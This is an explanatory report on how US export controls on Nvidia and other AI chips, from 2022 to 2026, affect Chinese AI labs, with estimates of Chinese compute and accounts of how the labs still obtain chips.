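# How US chip export controls affect Chinese AI labs and their researchers

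## What do the US controls restrict, and how have they changed since 2022?

Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules and decides on the licences. It has twice tightened the rules after Nvidia, the American company that designs most of these chips, released versions that stayed just within the limits. More recently it has allowed some sales again, but in November 2026 it extended the controls to chips that Chinese companies use remotely in data centres abroad.

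The buyers most affected are the companies that build large AI models in China. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund and became known worldwide in January 2025 for a cheap reasoning model that anyone could download. Moonshot AI, in Beijing, makes the Kimi models. Z.ai, called Zhipu until 2025, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. MiniMax, in Shanghai, makes language and video models. The others are large internet companies. Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud computing company, makes Qwen. ByteDance, which created TikTok, runs the Doubao chatbot. Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat, makes the Hunyuan models. Meituan, best known for food delivery, makes LongCat.

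### What the chips do

An accelerator (also called an AI chip or GPU) is a processor that performs thousands of multiplications and additions at once. A language model is made up of a very long list of numbers called parameters, and nearly all the work of building or running it consists of multiplying those numbers by others and adding the results. Training searches for good parameter values. The computer reads text, predicts the next piece of a word, measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly, repeating this over trillions of word pieces. Inference uses the finished model to answer people, without changing the parameters.

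How well a chip handles training and inference depends on its compute, memory and interconnect. Compute, the rate at which the chip multiplies and adds, largely sets the pace of training. Memory matters for its size, because the parameters have to fit, and for its bandwidth, the rate at which data moves from memory to the processor. To generate one word piece for one user, an accelerator must fetch every parameter it needs from memory but does very little arithmetic with each, so during inference the processor is often idle until the data arrive. Interconnect, the links between chips, matters because no single accelerator can train a leading model. Developers divide the work among thousands of chips that exchange results at every step, and slow links leave those chips idle.

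The US rules have limited all three at different times, and Nvidia has twice redesigned its products to stay within the limits then in force.

### October 2022: arithmetic and links together

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) said that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military planning and monitor its citizens, and that the rule was meant to limit China's access for such purposes. The licence requirement nevertheless covered every buyer in the country, including civilian businesses such as food-delivery companies. Officials pointed to China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which the state removes barriers between civilian research and the defence industry, making it hard for sellers to know where a product will end up. The same rule restricted machines for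 making advanced chips and required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories produce them.

The new licence requirement covered chips that met two conditions. First, the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, counting both directions and every connection except those to memory. Second, its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers in those operations, was at least 4,800. The Bureau said it would review most applications under a "presumption of denial", which for a Chinese AI lab was close to a ban.

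The 4,800 needs some explanation, because later rules build on it. A chip can usually do about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying speed by bit length cancels out the difference, so a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting one format instead of another. The Bureau's own example was a chip that does 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, or 300 trillion at 16 bits; either way the product is 4,800. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the measure got its present name, total processing performance or TPP, and a formal definition:

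TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulate steps a chip can perform per second, in trillions. Each step is a multiplication followed by an addition, which manufacturers count as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. In practice, one can multiply the operations per second on a data sheet by the bit length. Nvidia's data sheets often list a speed for "sparse" matrices, in which half the numbers are zeros that the chip skips, but the rule counts only the speed for ordinary, dense matrices, which is half as high.

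Nvidia's A100, introduced in 2020, does 312 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its successor, the H100, does about 989 trillion, for a TPP of roughly 15,800. The A100's links to other accelerators run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second and the H100's at 900. Both chips met both conditions, but the A100 met them so narrowly that officials probably set the thresholds to cover it.

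Nvidia responded with two products for the Chinese market, the A800 and the H800. The H800 is as fast as the H100 on the 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic that AI uses, and has the same TPP, more than three times the threshold. Nvidia cut the speed of NVLink, its connection between accelerators, from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second. The chip's connection to its host computer adds 128 gigabytes a second, for a total of 528, which is under 600. A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, and the H800 met only one. The A800 was an A100 with its links cut to the same speed.

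Labs training large models could tolerate the loss. Their chips took longer to exchange results, but engineers could hide part of that delay with better software, as DeepSeek's engineers later did.

### October 2023: the links drop out of the test

In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* that it had removed interconnect speed as a test for whether a chip needed a licence. Any data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more now needed one, however slow its links, so the A800 and H800 could no longer be sold to China without a licence. The Bureau's reason, quoted by Export Compliance Daily, was that chips below the 2022 limits "were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications".

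Officials also tried to prevent a workaround in which a designer could divide one large chip into several small ones, each with a TPP under 4,800, and sell more of them. The new rule added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres, counting only the parts made with modern, non-planar transistors. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 came under the strict controls if its density reached 5.92. The A100 has 826 square millimetres of silicon and a density of about 6.0, so the limit was again just below the A100's level.

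Below this, the Bureau set up a second tier for data-centre chips with a density under 5.92. It covered chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Sellers had to notify the government, which would decide within 25 days whether the sale could proceed or needed a licence.

The 2023 package also covered the foreign subsidiaries through which Chinese companies had been able to get controlled chips. The Bureau now required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to a company if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. It extended the chip controls to 21 other countries under US arms embargoes. It also required licences for a further group of countries through which chips might pass, but with a presumption of approval.

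By 2023 the stated purpose of the controls had shifted slightly. In 2022 officials had treated AI as one of several uses of advanced computing. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote specifically about AI models trained on advanced chips, and said that China wanted them in order to surpass the armed forces of the United States and its allies. When companies asked for longer notice of new rules, the Bureau defended its practice of giving little warning, saying that six months' notice in 2022 would have given Chinese users time to stockpile equipment and components. The argument is reasonable, although the 2022 rule still left Chinese labs free to buy A800s without a licence for about a year, and the later H800s for roughly seven months.

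### The H20: banned and released within a few months

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, made the opposite trade-off to the H800. It has the H100's full link speed of 900 gigabytes a second and more and faster memory than the H100, but it performs only 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about 15 per cent of the H100's rate. Its TPP is therefore 148 × 16 = 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which the second tier begins. The H20 uses the same 814-square-millimetre piece of silicon as the H100, with much of its arithmetic circuitry disabled, so its performance density is about 2.9, which is also below the limit of 3.2.

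The figures below come from Nvidia's data sheets, for the versions built for large servers. TPP follows from the formula.

| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Links between chips (GB/s) | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 80 | 2,039 | 600 | Licence needed since 2022 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 80 | 2,039 | 400 | Free until autumn 2023 |
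| H100 | 989 | about 15,800 | 80 | 3,350 | 900 | Licence needed since 2022 |
| H800 | 989 | about 15,800 | 80 | 3,350 | 400 | Free until autumn 2023 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 96 | 4,000 | 900 | Free until April 2025; licences promised from July 2025 |
| H200 | 989 | about 15,800 | 141 | 4,800 | 900 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |

The H20's reduced arithmetic speed makes training more expensive, because a lab needs between six and seven H20s to match the arithmetic of one H100 and has to pay for the power, space and cabling of all of them. It matters much less for inference when a chip serves few users, because speed then depends mainly on how fast the chip can read from memory. If a model with 40 billion parameters, stored in one byte each, is answering one user, the chip has to read 40 gigabytes from memory for each word piece. This takes an H20 about 10 milliseconds and an H100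 about 12. The arithmetic, some 80 billion operations, takes the H20 less than a third of a millisecond, so the H20 is slightly faster overall. The advantage fades when a server handles many users together, because one reading of the parameters then serves all of them and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, but the H20 remained a good chip for running models. That became more important as labs turned to models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and so need much more computing for inference.

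The October 2023 thresholds did not limit memory bandwidth. The government added a limit in April 2025 by notifying Nvidia directly instead of publishing a rule. Nvidia told investors that month that officials had informed it on 9 April that it would need a licence to sell China the H20, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments it might be unable to use.

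The requirement stayed in place, but in mid-July Nvidia announced that officials had assured it of licences. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said on television that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that Washington wanted Chinese developers to keep depending on American technology. He also linked the decision to a trade agreement on rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from these sales. Lutnick's case for selling chips to keep Chinese labs dependent is hard to reconcile with the reasoning of 2022 and 2023, when officials considered each additional chip a danger.

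In December 2024 the Bureau restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory used with every leading AI accelerator. This made it harder for Chinese companies to build substitutes for the restricted chips. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued worldwide quotas for AI chips, partly to stop them from reaching China through other countries. The Trump administration dropped the quotas in May, before companies had to comply.

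### The opening to the H200

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X in return for a 25 per cent fee to the US government, according to JD Supra. This was a much larger concession than allowing sales of the H20. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed and interconnect bandwidth as the H100, with more memory, and its TPP is nearly seven times that of the H20.

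The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) gave the change legal force on 15 January 2026. Exporters still need a licence, but the Bureau replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, narrowly qualifies for case-by-case review. Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation does not qualify; the B200, for example, has a TPP of about 36,000 and a memory bandwidth of about 8,000 gigabytes a second.

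To qualify, an exporter must certify that several conditions are met. The sale must not delay American customers' orders, and production for China must not take factory capacity away from chips for the United States. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers for use in the United States. That ceiling is fairly generous for a chip that went on sale there in 2024. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment before it leaves the country. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list remote users from China and seven other countries, including Russia and Iran.

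The relaxation applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. H200 exports to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, for example, still face a presumption of denial. Under these rules, a Chinese lab may now have a better chance of getting the chip at home than abroad.

Officials gave several reasons for the new policy. In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security cited the need to preserve American technological superiority and said the conditions should keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. That is a looser goal than denying China advanced chips for military use. Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary in charge of the Bureau, said in a Bureau release that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Trump's argument, quoted in the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review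 for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, was about jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers. US permission does not guarantee sales, because Beijing also limits purchases. According to a note in Roy (2026), *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, the White House adviser David Sacks said that China was "rejecting" the chip.

### The Entity List and Z.ai

Unlike the rules described so far, which apply to particular chips, the Entity List applies to particular customers. The Commerce Department keeps this list of organisations, and nobody may send them goods, software or technology covered by US export regulations without a licence. For most listed organisations, the requirement covers even items far below any performance threshold, such as ordinary server parts or commercial software with no military use. In some cases the department also restricts factories abroad. When it listed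 two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries in October 2023, it also required foundries, which make chips to other firms' designs, to obtain a licence before delivering to them. A chip designer can thereby lose access to the only factory able to make its product.

Zhipu, now Z.ai, was the first of China's prominent language-model start-ups to be added to the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security listed the company and several subsidiaries in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, saying that its AI research was helping to modernise China's armed forces. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and would not materially affect its business, though a start-up that depends on investors would probably say this whether or not it was true.

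For almost three months after Zhipu (now Z.ai) was added to the Entity List, other Chinese labs could buy H20s without a licence and Zhipu could not. Under the H200 policy, an exporter must certify that no end-user control, including the Entity List, prohibits the transaction, and the Chinese buyer must keep prohibited parties from using the chips over a network. This makes it harder for Zhipu to buy H200s or to rent time on those that another Chinese company has imported with a licence. Suppliers may also turn down legal business with Zhipu, because its name on a public list gives them an easy reason to. One commenter on the 2022 rule warned the Bureau that companies unsure of what the law required would "over-comply" and refuse legitimate business.

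The Entity List restricts what Z.ai can receive, so the company can still publish its models, and Americans can download them or pay to use them. Z.ai's researchers can also keep using open-source software that is freely available to the public, which generally falls outside the export regulations.

### The bills before Congress

The executive branch did everything described above under a 2018 export-control law that lets the Commerce Department change its rules without first asking for public comment. The H20 is an example of how quickly policy can reverse under this law. In December 2026, Congress was close to taking away some of the executive branch's discretion.

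The House's final text of the annual defence bill, published on 8 December, includes three bills on chips. Legislators add other measures to the defence bill because they treat it as certain to pass. The AI Overwatch Act, led by the Republican senator Jim Banks, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The package would also give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, according to Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026). The Chip Security Act deals with smuggling and would require businesses to track where their chips are. The MATCH Act would press US allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment. Chris McGuire, who worked on Biden's National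 Security Council, told Reuters that its sponsors had softened it but that it would still stop exports of several critical tools that China can buy today.

McGuire added that the bill would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. The department has had such a rule since November, but a later administration could withdraw it without Congress, which it could not do with a statute. As reported, the 18-month ban covers only Blackwell-class chips. H200 exports would still be open to case-by-case review, subject to whatever say Congress gains over individual exports.

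A similar attempt failed in 2025, when a lobbying campaign led by Nvidia and supported by the White House got the GAIN AI Act removed from that year's defence bill. In July 2026, members of Congress moved to attach the three present bills to the new defence bill, and China's government denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In the first days of December, lawmakers questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over whether he had knowingly helped restricted chips reach China. Huang denied passing on sensitive information. That week Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip bills for the first time, which allowed their supporters to put them in the defence package (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). On 9 December, The Business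 Times described Congress as on track to pass them within days.

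## How much compute do Chinese labs have compared with American ones?

China has far less AI compute than the United States. At the end of 2025, the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI compute, and American cloud companies owned about 16 million. Estimates for China range from one million to about three million, depending mostly on whether they include smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

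Analysts add up different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents. They divide the number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second by the number an H100 can do, so an A100 counts as about a third of an H100. The measure ignores memory, so it undervalues the H20 as a chip for inference. Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025. Those chips add only 224,000 H100-equivalents to its total.

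### How analysts count the chips

No public register shows who owns which chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates ownership by dividing the chips each designer has sold among buyers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) bases that division on company accounts, capital spending, analysts' estimates and the group's own study of large data centres. Nvidia, for example, has disclosed that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre business. Epoch AI's published methodology (2026) assigns every Huawei chip to China because the group has seen no sign of significant sales elsewhere.

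By one count, Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about one million H100-equivalents. Google alone owned about five million. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, the Chinese share has been falling, while the share held by the five largest American owners (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) rose from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025.

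The 5 per cent figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Zakaria tried to include both, and his total is nearly three times as high.

| How Chinese companies get the compute | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
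| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The top row is the most reliable, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies that report their sales. The figure for Chinese-made chips also rests on company reports, but it depends on the makers' specifications being accurate. Zakaria counts each of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips as about 0.77 of an H100. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites DeepSeek's own tests, which put it nearer 0.6. Using that figure would lower the total by about 110,000.

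Zakaria used simulations to estimate the number of smuggled and rented chips. He gave each unknown quantity a range of plausible values, had a computer draw from those ranges 200,000 times, and looked at the spread of the results, which are only as reliable as the ranges he chose. He first estimated smuggling in 2025 at 240,000 H100-equivalents. He raised that to 312,000 to include one case that had since become public, an alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell China $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that 660,000 had been smuggled through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million, according to the summary in its *Geopolitics of AI*.

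Rented chips are the weakest part of every estimate, because cloud companies do not publish how much of their capacity serves Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount between 670,000 and nine million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is hard to believe, because it would mean that Chinese companies rent more compute than the five largest American AI developers use combined. But nobody outside the cloud companies can rule out a figure like two million, which would add a third to Zakaria's total.

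His range for the total is also too wide. He added the four low ends to get the bottom and the four high ends to get the top, which assumes that every estimate is wrong in the same direction. If the errors are at least partly independent, the true 90 per cent range is narrower.

A reader of Zakaria's article pointed to a speech on a Chinese government website that put the country's AI computing power at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second, and an H100 does 0.989 petaflops of 16-bit operations. If that figure is for 16-bit operations, it is equivalent to 1.6 million H100s. Zakaria's estimate is 1.8 million, excluding the rented chips.

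### Estimating from the work the chips do

In a companion ChinaTalk article with the same main title, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino also arrived at 2.8 million, but he started from how much computing power China uses. He added up the work that Chinese AI systems do, including chatbots, business software, video generation, recommendations and surveillance, and estimated that it would keep 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock. Chips that serve users are idle part of the time, so he divided by 55 per cent to get 431,000 installed chips.

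To estimate the chips needed for training, Corvino began with the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model. He raised that figure by half because he suspects Chinese labs of under-reporting, then scaled it up to cover the runs and experiments of about twenty organisations, which gave 298 million chip-hours a year. If training chips work for four months a year at 80 per cent of capacity, China needs about 128,000 of them. This brings his minimum for the whole country to about 558,000 chips.

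Corvino got from there to 2.8 million by assuming that only 20 per cent of the chips China has acquired are working at any given moment, with the rest in transit, being installed, in reserve or waiting for the next training run. The total would be 5.6 million at 10 per cent and 1.9 million at 30 per cent, as he openly acknowledges. Because his total depends so heavily on this assumption, its match with Zakaria's is weak confirmation. It is weaker still because the 20 per cent refers to chips China has bought, while more than a third of Zakaria's total is chips it rents.

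Published ratios also differ because they count different chips. The American total of 16 million is about 16 times the number of chips that Chinese companies own legally, nine times the number inside China once smuggled chips are included, and a little under six times the total with rented chips. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) uses a ratio of nine to one. The writer Dan Wang gave a ratio of roughly seven to one in *America and China* (Freedom Frequency, November 2026).

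### OpenAI against the whole of China

*A big lesson of my China visit*, an Understanding AI newsletter article based on a ten-day tour of Chinese AI companies, cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. The estimate probably originated with Epoch AI, whose published figures give the same result.

OpenAI is the only leading lab that has disclosed its computing capacity in electrical power over several years. It had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) converts these figures to 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Compute grew faster than power because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI said in April 2026 that 660,000 smuggled chips would be roughly a third of China's total, which implies a total of about two million,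 not far above OpenAI's 1.7 million.

Epoch AI's count for OpenAI includes rented compute, which is nearly all that OpenAI uses, but the two million for China appears to leave out what Chinese companies rent abroad. Adding Zakaria's million rented chips puts China clearly ahead of OpenAI. But much of China's compute isn't used to build leading models. Corvino attributes about 32 per cent of it to recommendation systems, surveillance, military-related uses and a margin for things he may have missed. At the end of 2025, Chinese labs together had roughly as much compute available for language models as OpenAI did, and OpenAI had four American rivals of comparable size.

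| Developer | Compute in December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are less certain than OpenAI's because outsiders can't easily tell how much of each parent company's compute goes to its AI lab rather than to advertising or cloud customers.

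Epoch AI has not yet estimated how much compute Chinese labs have, and there is little evidence on individual companies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in a year as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Parrack assumes that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. That ratio may be about right for one of the internet giants, but it is far too low for DeepSeek if its founder's figures are correct.

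### What Liang Wenfeng told DeepSeek's investors

According to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng told investors at an online meeting on 20 May 2026 that his company had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months. A record of the meeting later circulated in China, but DeepSeek has not confirmed that it is genuine.

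He also put DeepSeek's compute at about a twentieth of the American level, which is hard to reconcile with the 20,000. OpenAI's fleet was about 87 times as large at the end of 2025, and even SpaceXAI's was about 30 times as large. A twentieth would have been right for OpenAI at the end of 2024, so Liang may have been using an old figure or counting only the compute that American labs use for training.

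The English versions of the record differ on the yuan amounts and the chips. One misstates the yuan amounts by a factor of ten, an easy mistake because Chinese counts large sums in units of 100 million. The Low Down, the newsletter of the consultancy Momentum Works, puts DeepSeek's funding round at 50 billion yuan, or about $7 billion, with 40 per cent from Liang himself. That is consistent with the figure of about 20 billion yuan for Liang's share given by Linas, a newsletter writer who used an English transcription checked against the full Chinese text. Yicai Global refers to "H-series" chips, while Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei's AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks* refers to H100s. The difference could matter because the H series also includes the much slower H20.

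Liang's main point was that the largest models have about 800 billion active parameters and China's most advanced ones have tens of billions, a gap of roughly ten times. Active parameters are those a model uses for each word piece, which in many recent models is only some of the total. Their number largely determines how much compute it takes to train and run a model. Digital Citizen gives the figure for Chinese models as "around 10 billion", which would make the gap 80 times but is probably a mistranslation. DeepSeek's V3 has 37 billion. The 800 billion figure is Liang's estimate, because the leading American labs don't publish their models' active parameter counts.

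Liang said a lab would need around 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s to train a model of that size. A rough calculation supports the first number. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each word piece: two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. With 800 billion active parameters and an assumed 50 trillion word pieces, the total is 6 × (8 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹³), or 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its 16-bit speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At that rate, DeepSeek's 20,000 chips would need almost a year. A GB300 is at least 2.5 times as fast, so 50,000 of them would finish in about eight weeks.

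Those 50,000 chips are equivalent to about 125,000 H100s. That is six times what DeepSeek has, about 7 per cent of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and almost exactly Corvino's estimate of all the chips China keeps for training.

Liang told the investors that DeepSeek could not afford such a run even if it spent all its new funding on compute. At American prices this looks too pessimistic. A rack of 72 GB300s costs about $4 million, so 50,000 chips would cost about $3 billion before buildings and power, well under half of the $7 billion. But DeepSeek cannot legally import them. Digital Citizen's version of the record says Huawei's systems cost 50 to 200 per cent more, which would raise the total to between $4 billion and $8 billion. The final run is also only part of the cost. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into experiments and smaller runs. These figures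 suggest that DeepSeek could just about afford a frontier-scale model without the controls, but probably cannot with them in place.

### Chips or money?

Liang has blamed the compute gap on both the supply of chips and Chinese companies' much lower capital spending. In the same meeting, he also discussed data labelling, in which skilled people write and grade examples for a model to learn from. He said that DeepSeek already has enough capital to expand as fast as it can, at a pace that "isn't set by money or cards", in The Low Down's translation. Labelling takes time to organise, however rich the company is. But a few minutes earlier he had said, inconsistently, that DeepSeek could not afford high-quality labelling on the American scale. Neither remark about labelling contradicts what he said about compute.

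American companies spend far more than Chinese ones. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, or about $18 billion a year. Press reports in December 2025 put ByteDance's 2026 budget at 160 billion yuan, about $23 billion. Tencent spent about $11 billion in 2024 and somewhat more in 2025. Together, the three Chinese companies spend a little over $50 billion a year, about a twelfth as much as the four American ones. Goldman Sachs forecast $70 billion for Chinese cloud companies in general, according to an opinion article, DC Journal's *The U.S. Can Win the AI Race*. That would be about a ninth of the four American companies' spending. OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, nearly as much as Alibaba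 plans to invest over three years.

If Washington had never imposed controls, and Chinese companies spent their present budgets on the same chips at the same prices as American companies, they would still add only a ninth to a twelfth as much compute each year. IFP, a Washington think tank, has estimated the opposite case, in which China receives no American chips, legal or smuggled. The American advantage in compute produced in 2026 would then be 21 to 49 times. Perfectly enforced controls would therefore make the gap in new compute about two to five times as wide as the difference in spending alone would make it. Actual enforcement is imperfect, so the controls have had a smaller effect so far.

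The main weakness of this calculation is that the budgets depend on the controls. Tencent told investors in November 2025 that it would spend less that year than planned because it could not get enough AI chips. Other companies have probably spent less for the same reason. A lab with more compute could also serve more customers and have more revenue to spend. Even if Chinese budgets doubled, though, American companies would still spend around five times as much.

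Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent the best Nvidia chips abroad, and Zakaria estimates that they rented about a million H100-equivalents. They could have rented far more with unlimited money, although Chinese rules on sending user data abroad also discourage renting, and some suppliers don't want Chinese customers. Beijing also restricts the supply of chips at home. China had received no H200s by April 2026, months after Trump agreed to the sales. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who wants stricter controls, conceded to a Senate committee in June that Chinese resistance may have been as much the reason as American licensing (Feith 2026, in *AI and the American Dream*).

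A lab's compute also depends on how the country's chips are divided among companies. Liang complained to the investors that China spreads its resources thin across far too many companies building the same kind of model, while the United States has perhaps three. He expects three or four serious competitors to remain. If he is right, each could have several times its current compute even if no more chips reach China.

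## How do Chinese labs still get Nvidia chips?

Chinese labs use Nvidia chips they bought before the rules tightened, buy chips under US licences, import them illegally, or rent them in data centres abroad. Aqib Zakaria estimates that renting accounts for a little over half of the foreign compute that Chinese companies use, and legal purchases and smuggling for just under a quarter each. Washington moved against renting in November 2026.

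### Chips bought before the rules tightened

Chinese companies bought large numbers of Nvidia chips between one US rule and the next. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $1 billion worth of A800s, about 100,000 chips, for delivery that year, and another $4 billion worth of chips for 2024. The October 2023 rule came before most of the 2024 order could be delivered. Even so, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that November that the company had one of the largest stocks of AI chips in China, and enough H800s to develop at least two more generations of its Hunyuan model.

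DeepSeek started with chips from its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, which had built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s for its trading research. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, according to the model's technical report.

The last rush was for the H20. The Information, an American technology news site, reported that Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion worth in the first three months of 2025. Far fewer arrived. Nvidia reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in late April, and said it could not ship another $2.5 billion worth because of the new licence requirement.

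By Zakaria's count, H20s provide about half the computing power in the legally bought stock, and most of the rest comes from A100s, A800s and H800s that are at least three years old. An A800 does about an eighth as much arithmetic as a GB300, the chip American labs were installing in 2026, and uses far more electricity for the same work. A lab can use such chips for experiments and for serving users, but they meet a smaller share of its needs each year.

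### Why licensed chips did not always arrive

In July 2025, two weeks after Nvidia announced that Washington would license the H20 again, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company to explain whether the chip contained a "backdoor". It cited calls in the US Congress for chips that report their location. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or remote off switch. In August, Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, especially for government work.

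Security was only one of the reasons. The Financial Times reported that senior Chinese officials felt insulted by Howard Lutnick's remark that Chinese developers should get "addicted" to American technology. They also wanted to protect Huawei and other Chinese chip designers, which need customers. A lab that can buy an H20 has little reason to spend months adapting its software to an unfamiliar chip. The same newspaper reported that in September regulators told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China, after concluding that Chinese products had caught up with the Nvidia chips Washington allowed. In November Reuters reported that Beijing had barred foreign AI chips from new data centres that receive state money.

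Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter ending in October 2025, roughly a ninetieth of what it sold in the quarter ending in April. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that large orders never came because of geopolitics and growing competition in China.

Much the same happened with the H200, although the labs showed more openly how much they wanted it. At the end of December 2025, Reuters reported that Chinese technology companies had ordered more than two million H200s for 2026, at about $27,000 each, when Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. That many chips would have more than doubled the compute inside China. They would also have cost $54 billion, which is more than Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent together spend on all their equipment in a year, so some of the orders must have been duplicates or attempts to get a place in the queue. Even so, the orders suggest that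 the companies could not easily do without the chip.

In January 2026, within days of the US rule that made H200 licences possible, Chinese customs officers told shipping agents that the chip was not permitted, according to Reuters. Officials also called in technology companies and told them to buy it only when necessary. Later that month, Reuters reported that Beijing had approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, and then a purchase by DeepSeek, all subject to conditions that officials were still writing. These purchases would have nearly doubled the legally bought stock. But buyers found the conditions too restrictive to place firm orders, one source told Reuters, and China had still received no H200s by April.

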